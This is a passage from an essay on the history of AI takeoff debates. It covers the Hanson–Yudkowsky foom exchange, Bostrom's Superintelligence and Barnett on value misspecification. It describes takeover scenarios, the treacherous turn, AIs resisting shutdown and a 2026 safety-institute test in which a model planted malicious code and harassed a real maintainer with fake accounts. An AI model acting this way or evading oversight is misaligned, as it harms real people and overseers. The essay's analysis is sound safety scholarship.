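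For now, people still direct the research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents had never seen the human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

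R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports a similar result. Researchers gave agents six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to review the results. The agents read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. But they kept pursuing approaches that weren't working, and the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

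These results fit with METR's. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use models mainly as assistants, and a model that cannot choose a good research question can still save a great deal of time for a person who can. Both tests also used released models, whereas METR's figures include newer ones that Anthropic had kept for itself.

### What carries over to copied models

Shulman was right that a developer might use its best workers before selling them. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers had help from several unreleased models. The company also removed from METR's report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing what drives the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). So at least some important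 knowledge does not leak immediately. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI are still competing with Anthropic, and no developer has pulled away from the rest in the way Shulman feared.

Hanson compared emulations to software, and expected the owners of a trained emulation to charge well above the cost of running it to recover the cost of training. AI companies have the same reason to do so. He also predicted that programmers would face competition from uploads before janitors did, because the first uploads would lack good bodies. Language models also lack bodies, and they write software but don't do janitorial work.

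His account of wages depended more on the copies being human. An emulated lawyer has to agree to be copied and needs something to live on, so her wage cannot stay below what the most willing person will accept. A language model does not negotiate, so the price of its work can fall to the cost of the chips and electricity that run it if enough companies compete to sell it. Hanson also expected selection to favor people who value a hard life. This has no direct counterpart for language models, because developers and customers decide which models to keep.

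The eviction problem may also be specific to minds copied from people. An emulated Alice would fear deletion because the original Alice feared death. Developers routinely start a model from the same saved weights for each task and end the instance afterwards, much as Shulman's superorganism would. They did not have to find a model willing to accept this. Whether a model could come to resist shutdown depends on its training, so Hanson's evidence from poor human societies is of little help in predicting it.

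Shulman's growth model requires only that workers can do research and run on computers, so the equation applies to language models. But he counted *e* in whole researchers. A copy of an experienced engineer would have her judgement about which experiments are worth running. The agents in the two tests were far better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them, and running ten times as many agents would not necessarily supply that judgement.

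His argument about loyalty also changes when applied to language models. Yudkowsky had classed emulations as modified humans, and Shulman's project would select people whose character their colleagues already knew. Copies of one language model also start with the same dispositions, but these come from training rather than from a person whom colleagues have known for years.

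## The 2011 debate over a "brain in a box in a basement"

In November 2008, Hanson was arguing with Shulman about emulations and with Yudkowsky about designed AI, both on the same blog. He opened the debate with Yudkowsky by describing an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He counted only three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had produced a large and lasting increase in the world's growth rate.

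Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, though he considered farming too low a standard. He thought an AI that could redesign itself would qualify.

Hanson then listed the factors that determine how large a lead the winner of a technological race gains. The lead tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and small if competitors share standards, buy from one another or can copy what they see. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added a few of his own, so they mostly disagreed about which kind of race the race to build AI would be.

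### Searching for better designs

Yudkowsky based his argument on what he called optimization power, the ability to find rare things in a very large space of possibilities. Kaj Sotala, who summarized the exchange for Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, gives the example of joining atoms at random, which would soon produce a molecule containing carbon but might not produce a living cat in the lifetime of the universe. Evolution made cats because it keeps what works and searches nearby for something better.

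The speed of such a search depends on its resources, how efficiently it uses them, and how easy the next improvement is to find. Evolution gained resources as life spread, but its method hardly changed. People search far more efficiently, and Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to become even more efficient, because each success would improve its method of searching.

Hanson distrusted this argument because it relied on a few events, most of them in the distant past. Economists had tested their models of innovation on many cases, and he thought those models were a safer guide to something nobody had seen. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

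They also argued about a real program, Eurisko, which Lenat had written before he started Cyc. Eurisko could modify itself, and it improved for a while before the improvements ran out. Lenat concluded that it had stalled because it had too little knowledge, and he intended Cyc to collect enough common sense to read and learn on its own. Hanson found this plausible. If a program needs a vast stock of knowledge before it can learn quickly, a clever design alone will not make it very capable.

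Yudkowsky thought Cyc had almost no real knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string of letters to see what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play the same chess. Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple logic, but nothing in it would connect its symbol for Paris with the city. Hanson objected that people would fail this test too, because nobody could hold a conversation if random strings replaced all the words.

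### The vote at Jane Street

On 29 June 2011, the two men debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Yudkowsky spoke for the motion and Hanson against it. Before the debate, 45 people in the audience voted for the motion and 40 against. Afterwards, 32 voted for it and 33 against.

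Hanson wrote that he had "won", but that contrarians usually win such debates. A reader noted in a comment under *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the margin moved by only six votes, while 20 people dropped out of the count. The moderator, who called the tally "highly unscientific", said many more people were now undecided. The debate seems to have made the audience less sure without clearly moving it to either side.

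In his opening remarks, Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to picture a scenario that someone else had called "a brain in a box in a basement". He admitted stealing the phrase because he liked it so much, but he didn't say whom he took it from. Hanson didn't name the person in his own accounts of the debate either, so it is still unclear who coined it. Garfinkel later used the phrase for a picture he was criticizing, and Byrnes revived it for one he was defending.

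In Yudkowsky's version, the small team combines some deep new insights of its own with published ones. When a questioner asked whether the team would release anything before it was ready to take over the world, Yudkowsky said, "We were not planning to have any windows in the basement." In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, he says the work does not necessarily have to happen in the basement of his own organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

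At least one person in the audience mistook the "brain" for an artificial human brain. He asked why it should be faster than a real one, and said rivals could easily catch up if it ran at a billionth of the speed. Yudkowsky replied that the team would not be building a human brain, which he called "a completely crap design".

His example was the Wason selection task, a puzzle from psychology. Four cards show 4, 7, A and K, and the rule is that any card with an even number on one side has a vowel on the other. To check the rule, a person has to turn over the 4 and the K, but most people choose the wrong cards. Yudkowsky hoped to build an AI so unlike a brain that nobody could say how fast it ran compared with a person. At first it might do arithmetic immensely faster than people and scientific research a bit more slowly.

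### A few deep insights

Yudkowsky began his case with the size of the human genome. He said at least 90% of its 750 megabytes was almost certainly junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes to specify the whole body. He concluded that the brain was not very complicated compared with an operating system such as Windows Vista, although he found it shocking that something so simple could be so powerful.

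Readers of *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* disputed how much of the genome is junk. One observed that a megabyte containing a thousand deep insights would be much harder to understand than an enormous file that mostly described simple parts. The genome limits the length of the brain's description, but not the number of ideas in it. The genome also leaves out everything a person learns after conception, and Hanson thought that learning supplied most of a mind's power.

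The comparison with chimpanzees was more important to Yudkowsky's argument. Their ancestors separated from ours about five million years ago, which he thought gave evolution too little time to build much new machinery. Brain scans show almost the same areas in both species, some of them larger in people. Yet chimpanzees do no science, though they know things people don't, such as how to draw a branch out of an anthill covered in ants. Yudkowsky also mentioned Kanzi, an ape who picked up some human communication as a baby by watching researchers teach his mother, but who never went on to do science. He argued that if a small change in brain architecture made that much difference among apes, a small change in a program might make as much difference.

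Hanson thought the crucial change was language, because it let people pass on what they had learned. He accepted that this gave humans an overwhelming advantage over chimpanzees, who could neither copy them nor trade with them. But he asked how many such changes were left to find. An AI that acquired culture would only be catching up with people. To overtake the whole world from a basement, it would need other discoveries as powerful that nobody else had made.

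Yudkowsky guessed that about ten major insights were missing: "Definitely not one. Not a thousand. Probably not a hundred either." He had taken the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality as an example of one insight, looked through an encyclopedia of cognitive science, and estimated how many more of that size it would take to fill the gaps. He admitted that this was one of the more intuitive parts of his case. (The partial transcript has him saying that the brain probably does involve a thousand deep insights. The full transcript has "can't" at that point, which fits the rest of what he said.)

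His last main argument was about speed. He held up a laptop that ran at about two billion cycles per second and compared this with about 200 for neurons. If a new architecture let a computer think as a person does, but a million times faster, it would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He added that the time since Socrates would pass in about eight hours, although the correct figure at that rate is about 21 hours.

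The comparison leaves out what Good had noticed in 1965, that neurons are slow but billions of them work at once. A fast clock therefore doesn't necessarily mean fast thinking. Hanson objected instead that rival teams would have the same chips, so speed would give one team an advantage only if no other team had a program that could use it.

Another questioner asked how a machine could take over the world when it would still have to build mines and factories at the same pace as everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that if the AI could work out how proteins fold, it could email a DNA sequence to a laboratory, receive the proteins within 72 hours, and use them to build its own infrastructure.

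Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialized program, largely solved the problem of predicting protein structures in 2020, and a group at the University of Washington came close to its accuracy within a year. Nobody has built molecular factories as a result. A superintelligence might do more with the same predictions, but predicting structures was evidently not the only obstacle.

### A great many small ones

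Hanson said the basement team reminded him of a Bond villain, or of Jules Verne's Captain Nemo, who develops submarines far ahead of everyone else with only a few helpers. Real inventors, he argued, start with a few good ideas and then need an enormous amount of detail, which usually comes from many people in many places. Locomotives became faster and more efficient through a long series of small improvements. A programming language with many users tends to improve faster than one with few, because more people are there to improve it. (Yudkowsky said he suspected that Jane Street used a programming language of its own. Somebody in the audience corrected him: it was "esoteric", not proprietary.)

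Hanson's main analogy was between minds and cities. He predicted that if planners built a new city in the desert, with roads, pipes and subways better placed than New York's, few people would move there, because New York's value comes from all its people and the many specific things they do. In a 2010 blog post, he had imagined geniuses who discover a deep theory of cities, build a perfect one, and use the profits to conquer the world. Nobody worries about this "city-ularity", he wrote, because cities work well when people get many details right. He thought that minds, too, work well when many details are right.

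Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is more like a car than a city, because a car is a machine with a particular design that does a particular job. He also argued that Hanson had to show both that a mind needs a lot of content and that there was no "master trick" for learning or producing content quickly. Yudkowsky gave science as an example of such a trick, since the experimental method worked in both chemistry and biology.

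Hanson thought that machines were far behind people and would have to inherit what people already knew, because a box that had to rediscover everything on its own would never catch up. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could download most of this knowledge from the internet once it was able to understand it.

They also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson said that Silicon Valley companies accept that their ideas will leak when employees leave, because they learn from other companies' leaks. Yudkowsky thought that an organization that made secrecy a priority could achieve it, and gave the US National Security Agency as an example. An audience member suggested that a single key idea might leak more easily than a huge database of connected knowledge. This is awkward for both men, because rivals could quickly copy the crucial advance if Yudkowsky was right about architecture, while the leader's advantage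 might be hard to copy if Hanson was right about content.

Hanson did accept one way that a single team could get far ahead. An emulation is useless until it works, and then it works as well as a person. If computers were already cheap when that happened, the first team to succeed could run many copies at once. He thought it more likely that computers would still be expensive.

### Returns and delays

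In 2013, Hanson restated his case. He thought the last three jumps in growth were useful, if weak, evidence about the next one, though he did not believe that any law of history required it to resemble them. Such jumps were very rare, and each had spread its gains more equally than the one before. A year earlier, Yudkowsky had complained that people who argue this way play "reference class tennis", in which each player insists on a favourite comparison and nobody can settle which one applies.

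In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that the central question was how much further improvement an AI gets from reinvesting each improvement. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and grows exponentially if it leads to more than one. Fermi's reactor had an average of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

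The doubling took as long as two minutes because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay, and without them the average would have been below one. If the reactor had reached 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of an explosion depends on how soon the returns arrive as well as how large they are. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the returns arrive almost at once, because the AI can rewrite its software or take over more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

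He also described a "fizzle", in which each gain in ability requires exponentially more computing than the last, and a slower "combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. He attributed roughly this last view to Hanson.

### AlphaGo Zero and other verdicts

A post on Econlib (2016) judged that Hanson had won the debate. Its author saw no reason to find Yudkowsky's scenarios plausible, and said he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived before his younger son was old enough to drive, in ten years' time. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities within those ten years. This weakens the case for dismissing a local takeoff because progress was slow in 2016, though it does not make one more likely.

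In October 2017, Google DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned partly from games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played against itself, and after three days it was better than any person. It was also simpler, using one neural network instead of two.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side. Go players had built up their knowledge over centuries, and DeepMind's program played better without any of it. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's theory, such accumulated knowledge should have prevented rapid gains. Yudkowsky had not predicted the result himself, writing that "reality held a more extreme position than I did", and he had lost money betting against such fast progress.

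Hanson answered that programmers had been finding simple, general tools for decades, and that sorting methods and linear regression also outperform people at many narrow tasks. He had never claimed that there were no more such tools to find, and he thought doing most of the work in an economy would still take very complex combinations of them. He therefore considered one more tool very little evidence either way.

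Go is also unusual because a program can produce all the experience it needs by playing against itself, and the rules always determine who won. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, though he noted that people had still taken centuries to learn the game. A lawyer or a biologist cannot learn the job from the rules alone. AlphaGo Zero was therefore good evidence that a program can do without human knowledge in some fields, but not that it can do so in most.

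Hanson has not changed his mind much. He titled his 2014 response to Bostrom's book on superintelligence "I Still Don't Get Foom". In 2023, after ChatGPT had made language models famous, he argued that the scenario still required a series of unlikely events, including a sudden growth in ability that the system's owners fail to notice. Yudkowsky has since said that AI based on neural networks became capable and general much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson.

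Researchers still cite the exchange. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) refers to it for disagreements about diminishing returns and other limits on self-improvement.

### Testing both sides against language models

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky described an extremely local takeoff and an extremely global one. He warned that the features of either one might not all occur together, and language models have features of both.

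| | Extremely local | Extremely global | Language models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading projects | Few | Very many | Few |
| Research | Leaders keep most of it private | Very little stays secret | The basic design is public, but leaders keep many newer methods private |
| Sharing between AIs | Improvements fit only the AI that made them | AIs trade improvements freely | Methods carry over to other models, but weights mostly do not |
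| Main source of progress | The leading AI's changes to itself | The world economy and published research | Company researchers, with growing help from AI |
| Leads | A few days' lead becomes decisive | Leads stay small | No developer has pulled away from the rest |

Hanson was right that machines would have to inherit what people know. Language models get most of that knowledge from human writing, and an untrained model with the same design can do nothing useful. A few hundred lines of code can describe the basic network, while the trained weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes.

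Yudkowsky had said that the AI would get its knowledge from the internet, but he expected it to become intelligent first. Language models instead acquired much of their intelligence by training on internet text.

He was right about Cyc, however. Nobody types facts into a language model one at a time. Training also starts under conditions much like those of his test, because the program represents each token by an arbitrary number and starts with random weights. The model has to learn everything about Paris, for example, from how people use the word.

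The range of tasks that one design can handle also fits Yudkowsky's view better. In 2011, Hanson cited Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as evidence that success came from combining many small contributions. Developers now use much the same kind of network, the transformer, to translate, write software and answer legal questions. Training such a network to predict text looks much like the master trick that Yudkowsky said Hanson had to rule out.

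But this trick did not give any one team control of the field. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and other companies soon built on it. Making it work well also took a lot of detailed engineering and far more computing power than earlier systems had used. Hanson said in 2011 that most AI successes come when hardware becomes cheap enough to use old methods more vigorously. This fairly describes neural networks, which were already decades old.

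Only large or very well-funded companies can afford to develop a leading system from scratch, which rules out most small teams working in a basement. Hanson had pictured an industry of many suppliers, and neither he nor Yudkowsky paid much attention to the possibility that a few rich companies would lead. One reader came closer to this outcome in a comment on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, suggesting that a secretive organization could get ahead and stay ahead if it was big and well funded enough.

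The expense also slows the feedback that Yudkowsky expected. An AI that helps design its successor has to wait while a company trains the new model, often for months, and perhaps while it builds another data centre. AI agents can shorten some of these delays by writing better training software, but they still need the chips.

Nobody can tell yet whether the Jane Street motion was right. It was only about whether the first movers would control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers and industrialists did. A few large companies could gain that share even if nobody builds an AI in a basement and no single machine suddenly becomes much more capable.

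## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the source of a machine's goals

The Jane Street debate was about how far one AI could pull ahead of the rest of the world. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asked what such an AI would do with its lead. He thought our fate would depend on a machine that far surpassed us, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. People would have the advantage of building the machine, but they would probably get only one try, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing those goals.

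Bostrom thought it "somewhat likely" that somebody would build such a machine this century. He warned that many points in the book were probably wrong, though he considered the published alternatives substantially worse.

### Five routes and one agent

Bostrom considered three other routes to superintelligence besides designed AI and whole brain emulation: raising human intelligence biologically, connecting brains to computers, and improving the networks and organizations through which people think together. He estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would raise a child's IQ by at most 11 or 12 points, and this route is slow because the child must then grow up. Having several routes made him more confident that someone would eventually reach superintelligence, since progress could continue if one route were blocked.

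Most of the book nevertheless concerns a single designed agent, mainly because of how Bostrom expected a takeoff to work. He expressed its speed as a fraction:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ recalcitrance,

where recalcitrance is the difficulty of making the system any better. As with Shulman's emulated researchers, progress speeds up once the AI does most of the design work, unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly.

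In a fast takeoff, the leading project's AI could gain what Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to take over the world, and everyone else would have to live with its goals. One chapter considers a world of many AIs and discusses many of the same topics as Hanson, including wages, voluntary slavery and superorganisms, but even in that chapter Bostrom asked whether a single power would eventually take control.

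### How a small error could become a catastrophe

Bostrom's argument about goals starts from the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. For example, a program could have one part that predicts what would happen after each possible action and another that scores each outcome. The program then takes the action with the highest score. A programmer can replace the scoring rule without changing the predictor, so the program would be equally intelligent whether its goal was to count grains of sand or to cure diseases.

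Under Bostrom's definition of intelligence, a machine could discover moral truths and still have no reason to act on them, though some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent mind would do both. But his orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible, not which goals a particular way of building AI is likely to produce.

AIs with very different final goals might still share some intermediate ones. Whether an AI's goal is to cure diseases or to count sand, it can do more if nobody switches it off or changes its goal. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the notes for an online discussion of the book, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggested that advanced AIs would tend to want resources and to avoid being killed. Bostrom's list also includes keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent and developing better technology.

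The builders of a designed agent have to supply its final goal, and Bostrom thought they would find this very hard. No programming language has a command for happiness, so they would have to define the word in simpler terms, and then define those, until they reached arithmetic and memory addresses. The AI would give no weight to anything they left out. An AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, because this is more reliable than amusing them.

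Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that manages a factory and has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips. Changing the goal to exactly one million paperclips might not prevent this. If the AI has made a million and is 99.9% sure of its count, checking again could raise this to 99.99%, and its goal gives it no reason to save resources. A careful reasoner never becomes completely certain, so it always has something to gain from another check. The programmers could tell it to settle for being 99% sure, but it might still choose an extreme plan to reach that level.

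Engineers had already seen a harmless version of the problem in an experiment that Bostrom describes. An evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without one of the usual parts. It produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. A powerful search can evidently pass a test in a way its designers never considered, although this circuit did nothing to acquire resources or protect itself.

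Testing might not reveal a bad goal either. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because it expects people to switch it off if it doesn't, and pursues its real goal once they no longer can. This weakens the case for trusting an AI because it has behaved well in a box.

The argument is most convincing for an agent that maximizes one fixed score over everything in the world. Bostrom wrote less about why developers would end up with such an agent, and Garfinkel later complained that the book contains little about machine learning.

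### A copy that arrives with human motives

An emulated lawyer would already want happiness for herself and her family, so nobody would have to define it for her. She would also know without instructions that people do not want their city turned into paperclips. In 2008, Yudkowsky had grouped emulations with modified humans, separately from designed AI.

Many people who worried about AI therefore saw emulation as a safer way to reach AGI. Anna Salamon and Shulman developed the case at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organization, which became MIRI in 2013. In a 2011 conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reports that the "vast majority" of participants in a 2009 workshop held this view in an informal poll. She argues that a project could use what psychologists already know about people to choose whom to copy and to design institutions for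 the copies in advance. Emulations that ran fast and in large numbers could also help monitor less humanlike AIs.

Speed might also give a project more time for safety work. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on her work with Shulman, Salamon noted that the United States built the atomic bomb four years before the next country. If a project had the same lead in emulation and ran its emulations a thousand times as fast as people, the emulations would have four thousand years, by their own clocks, to work on safety.

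This assumes that the project has enough computers to run the emulations at that speed, and that they can make progress mostly by thinking. Any AI program they tested would seem to them to run a thousand times more slowly. Salamon considered this an advantage, because they could keep better track of what the program was doing. She cited Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The decline would stop for emulations that sped up along with the computers.

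Salamon did not think human values guaranteed a good outcome, and she illustrated their drawbacks with a picture of marching soldiers. Competition could erode good values, and editing an emulated brain might quickly make it inhuman. Emulation would also be only a stage on the way to AGI, since emulated researchers could design it faster than human ones. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) considered how a project might proceed if it could not rely on its first emulations to be stable, loyal and humane.

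Salamon was least certain that anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs faster computers, better brain imaging and better models of neurons, and all three would also speed up brain-like AI. Bostrom also worried that researchers who learned how the cortex works might build a powerful learning machine long before they could copy anyone's memories and attachments. The machine would have some of a brain's abilities without a person's motives, and its builders might not fully understand it. He thought such a machine would probably be more dangerous than either a faithful copy or a mind designed from mathematical principles.

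He also pointed out that humanity faces one dangerous transition if AI comes first, but two if emulation comes first, because AI will still follow. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, while emulation has a 10% chance but lets emulated researchers reduce the later risk from AI to 15%. The total risk with emulation first is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%, which makes it the safer route. Now suppose that half of all attempts at emulation instead produce brain-inspired AI, which carries a 50% risk. The average risk of attempting emulation is then about 37%, which is worse than going straight to AI.

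Nobody knows the real numbers, and Salamon concluded only that speeding up emulation research was "at least worth investigating". Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* describes a 2019 workshop that returned to the question, with interviews of Sandberg, Goertzel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The neural networks behind today's AI borrow a little from the brain, but they did not come from attempts to copy one.

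### How the argument reached funders and the press

Tallinn first heard about the danger of badly designed goals from the Singularity Institute. In May 2011, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called him to ask whether the institute's work was useful. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited the transcript together and continued the argument by email.

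Tallinn put the chance that people would die in an AI disaster at 10% or more. He compared his position to having a terminal disease, and the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought the bomb comparison assumed too much understanding. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what they expected, and the actions they expected to defuse it might be the most likely to set it off. He suggested that a company like Google or Facebook might soon change everyone's idea of what an intelligent system was. Tallinn doubted that any company would, except possibly Google. Google researchers published the transformer six years later.

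Karnofsky questioned whether a powerful AI had to be an agent at all. Google Maps shows its user a route but doesn't drive the car. A far more capable program could likewise predict the results of various actions and only report them. Tallinn answered that such a program would be only one step from disaster. Somebody could attach a simple second program that repeatedly queried it for the best way to reach some goal, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, and carried out the answers.

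Developers have since done something similar with language models, for much more ordinary purposes. The first models the public used mostly produced text, and companies then gave them tools and let them act. This supports Tallinn's point that an adviser can easily become an agent. It also fits Karnofsky's view that a very capable system could start as an adviser, without first rewriting its own code.

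In 2013, Karnofsky and Amodei questioned Yudkowsky again, together with the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in a conversation that Open Philanthropy published. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, thought the easiest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". MIRI instead wanted to build a system designed for safety from the beginning.

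Amodei asked whether such a system could include a neural network for vision, since nobody would understand exactly how it classified images. Yudkowsky was willing to include a well-understood learning algorithm if it only formed beliefs about the world. He was nervous about letting it choose actions, and much more nervous about letting it choose how the AI would modify itself. He also doubted that anyone could add a safe overall design to a large AI after it was finished. Steinhardt argued that developers could, with enough technical work on safety. Developers of language models have largely followed Steinhardt's approach.

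Muehlhauser said he was starting a reading group on a nearly complete draft of Bostrom's book. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, gave these ideas an academic home. In the book's acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Yudkowsky, Hanson, Shulman, Salamon and Tallinn, along with Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. So before the book came out, its argument had already reached people who built AI or paid for it.

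It soon reached a much wider public. Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates all warned about superhuman AI in 2014 or 2015. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book for the academic journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. Khatchadourian (2015) wrote about Bostrom for *The New Yorker* in *The Doomsday Invention*, under a headline about whether AI would bring "utopia or destruction". Peter Norvig of Google remarked that people had suddenly gone from outrage at AI's failure to outrage at its possible success.

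Some of the images associated with the argument fit a designed agent better than others. A bomb has a mechanism that an expert can study in advance, and a paperclip maximizer has a goal that somebody wrote down. Bostrom opened his book with a fable about sparrows who decide to find an owl's egg, raise the owl to help with their nests, and work out how to tame it later. The sparrows would have to train a creature that already had motives nobody had designed, which is closer to the position of a company with a newly trained network.

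### Barnett's argument about language models

No programmer writes a language model's goals, and the model is not a copy of any one person. In 2014, Bostrom warned against using massive computing power as a substitute for mathematical insight, because developers might then succeed without fully understanding what they had built. That describes the training of a language model fairly well, but the resulting model will not necessarily pursue a badly written goal without limit.

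Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that OpenAI's GPT-4, which usually did what its user meant, should make people less worried about one part of the old argument. To illustrate the worry, Yudkowsky had told a story about a person who wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building but doesn't say that he wants her alive and unhurt. Nate Soares of MIRI had used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI.

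Barnett was interested in whether people could get a machine to give them a usable measure of how good or bad an outcome was. He thought GPT-4 could already do this in text nearly as well as an average person, and that later models could do it for images and other kinds of data. MIRI's researchers had expected even this to be difficult. Barnett was not accusing them of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand people. An AI might understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or keep silent.

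They replied that the main difficulty had always been getting an AI to care. MIRI's 2017 research agenda gives the example of people, who do not give up contraception when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, because understanding the process that made them does not change what they want. A mind also acquires goals differently from beliefs. An AI's false beliefs tend to get corrected because they make its plans fail, but an AI with a bad goal can be very successful.

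Barnett has the stronger argument about what MIRI used to think. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be hard. In 2010, when somebody suggested that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." If AI learned to understand language only just before it became overwhelmingly powerful, people would have no time to use that understanding to make it safe. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect language models to become so good so early.

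How reassuring this is depends partly on how the model's judgement is used. It may be good enough to choose between ordinary plans, yet fail if a much more capable system searches billions of strange plans for the one that scores highest. The evolved radio receiver is a small example of what such a search can find. Some of Barnett's critics also used "human values" to mean what people would want after long reflection. Barnett thought this standard was too high, since ordinary human judgement would have been enough for the wish in Yudkowsky's story to go well.

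Barnett restated his case a year later, writing that people around 2015 commonly expected a general AI to receive a specific goal and follow it rigidly to its logical extreme. Language models, by contrast, generally carry out instructions as their users intend. He did not claim that they care about human welfare, so his argument leaves open what a model will do when its task conflicts with someone else's interests.

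### When a model's answers and actions differ

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered such a conflict in July 2026 while testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that this did no real-world harm.

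AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. They gave the model a summary of its work so far and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers also edited the summary repeatedly to make it clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026).

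This is good evidence for MIRI's distinction between knowing and caring, because the model's correct answers about harm did not govern what it did. But unlike a paperclip maximizer, the model had a limited task, and it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It never argued on bad grounds that they were real, so its errors consistently favoured carrying on.

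The experiment also partly supports Barnett. If a model can recognize that an action is harmful, developers can ask a separate instance whether the action is harmful and block it if the answer is yes. They would still need to make sure the second instance was given the facts and not just the first one's justifications. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor.

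They found similar results in models from other developers, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5. Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original transcript. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The original test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases, but that would not explain why models differed in the same replay. Differences in training or ability might, but none of the models contains a written goal that researchers could inspect to find out.

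## Garfinkel and Drexler on gradual progress

Reading *Superintelligence* first drew Ben Garfinkel into research on AI. A few years later he was a research fellow at Bostrom's institute and no longer found the book's main argument very convincing. He explained why in his interview with Lempel and colleagues, which came out in July 2020, about a year after he recorded it. He complained that the book contains little about machine learning, recalling that its chapter on giving a machine goals has about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, which was then the main way to train advanced agents.

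### A jump that few had argued for

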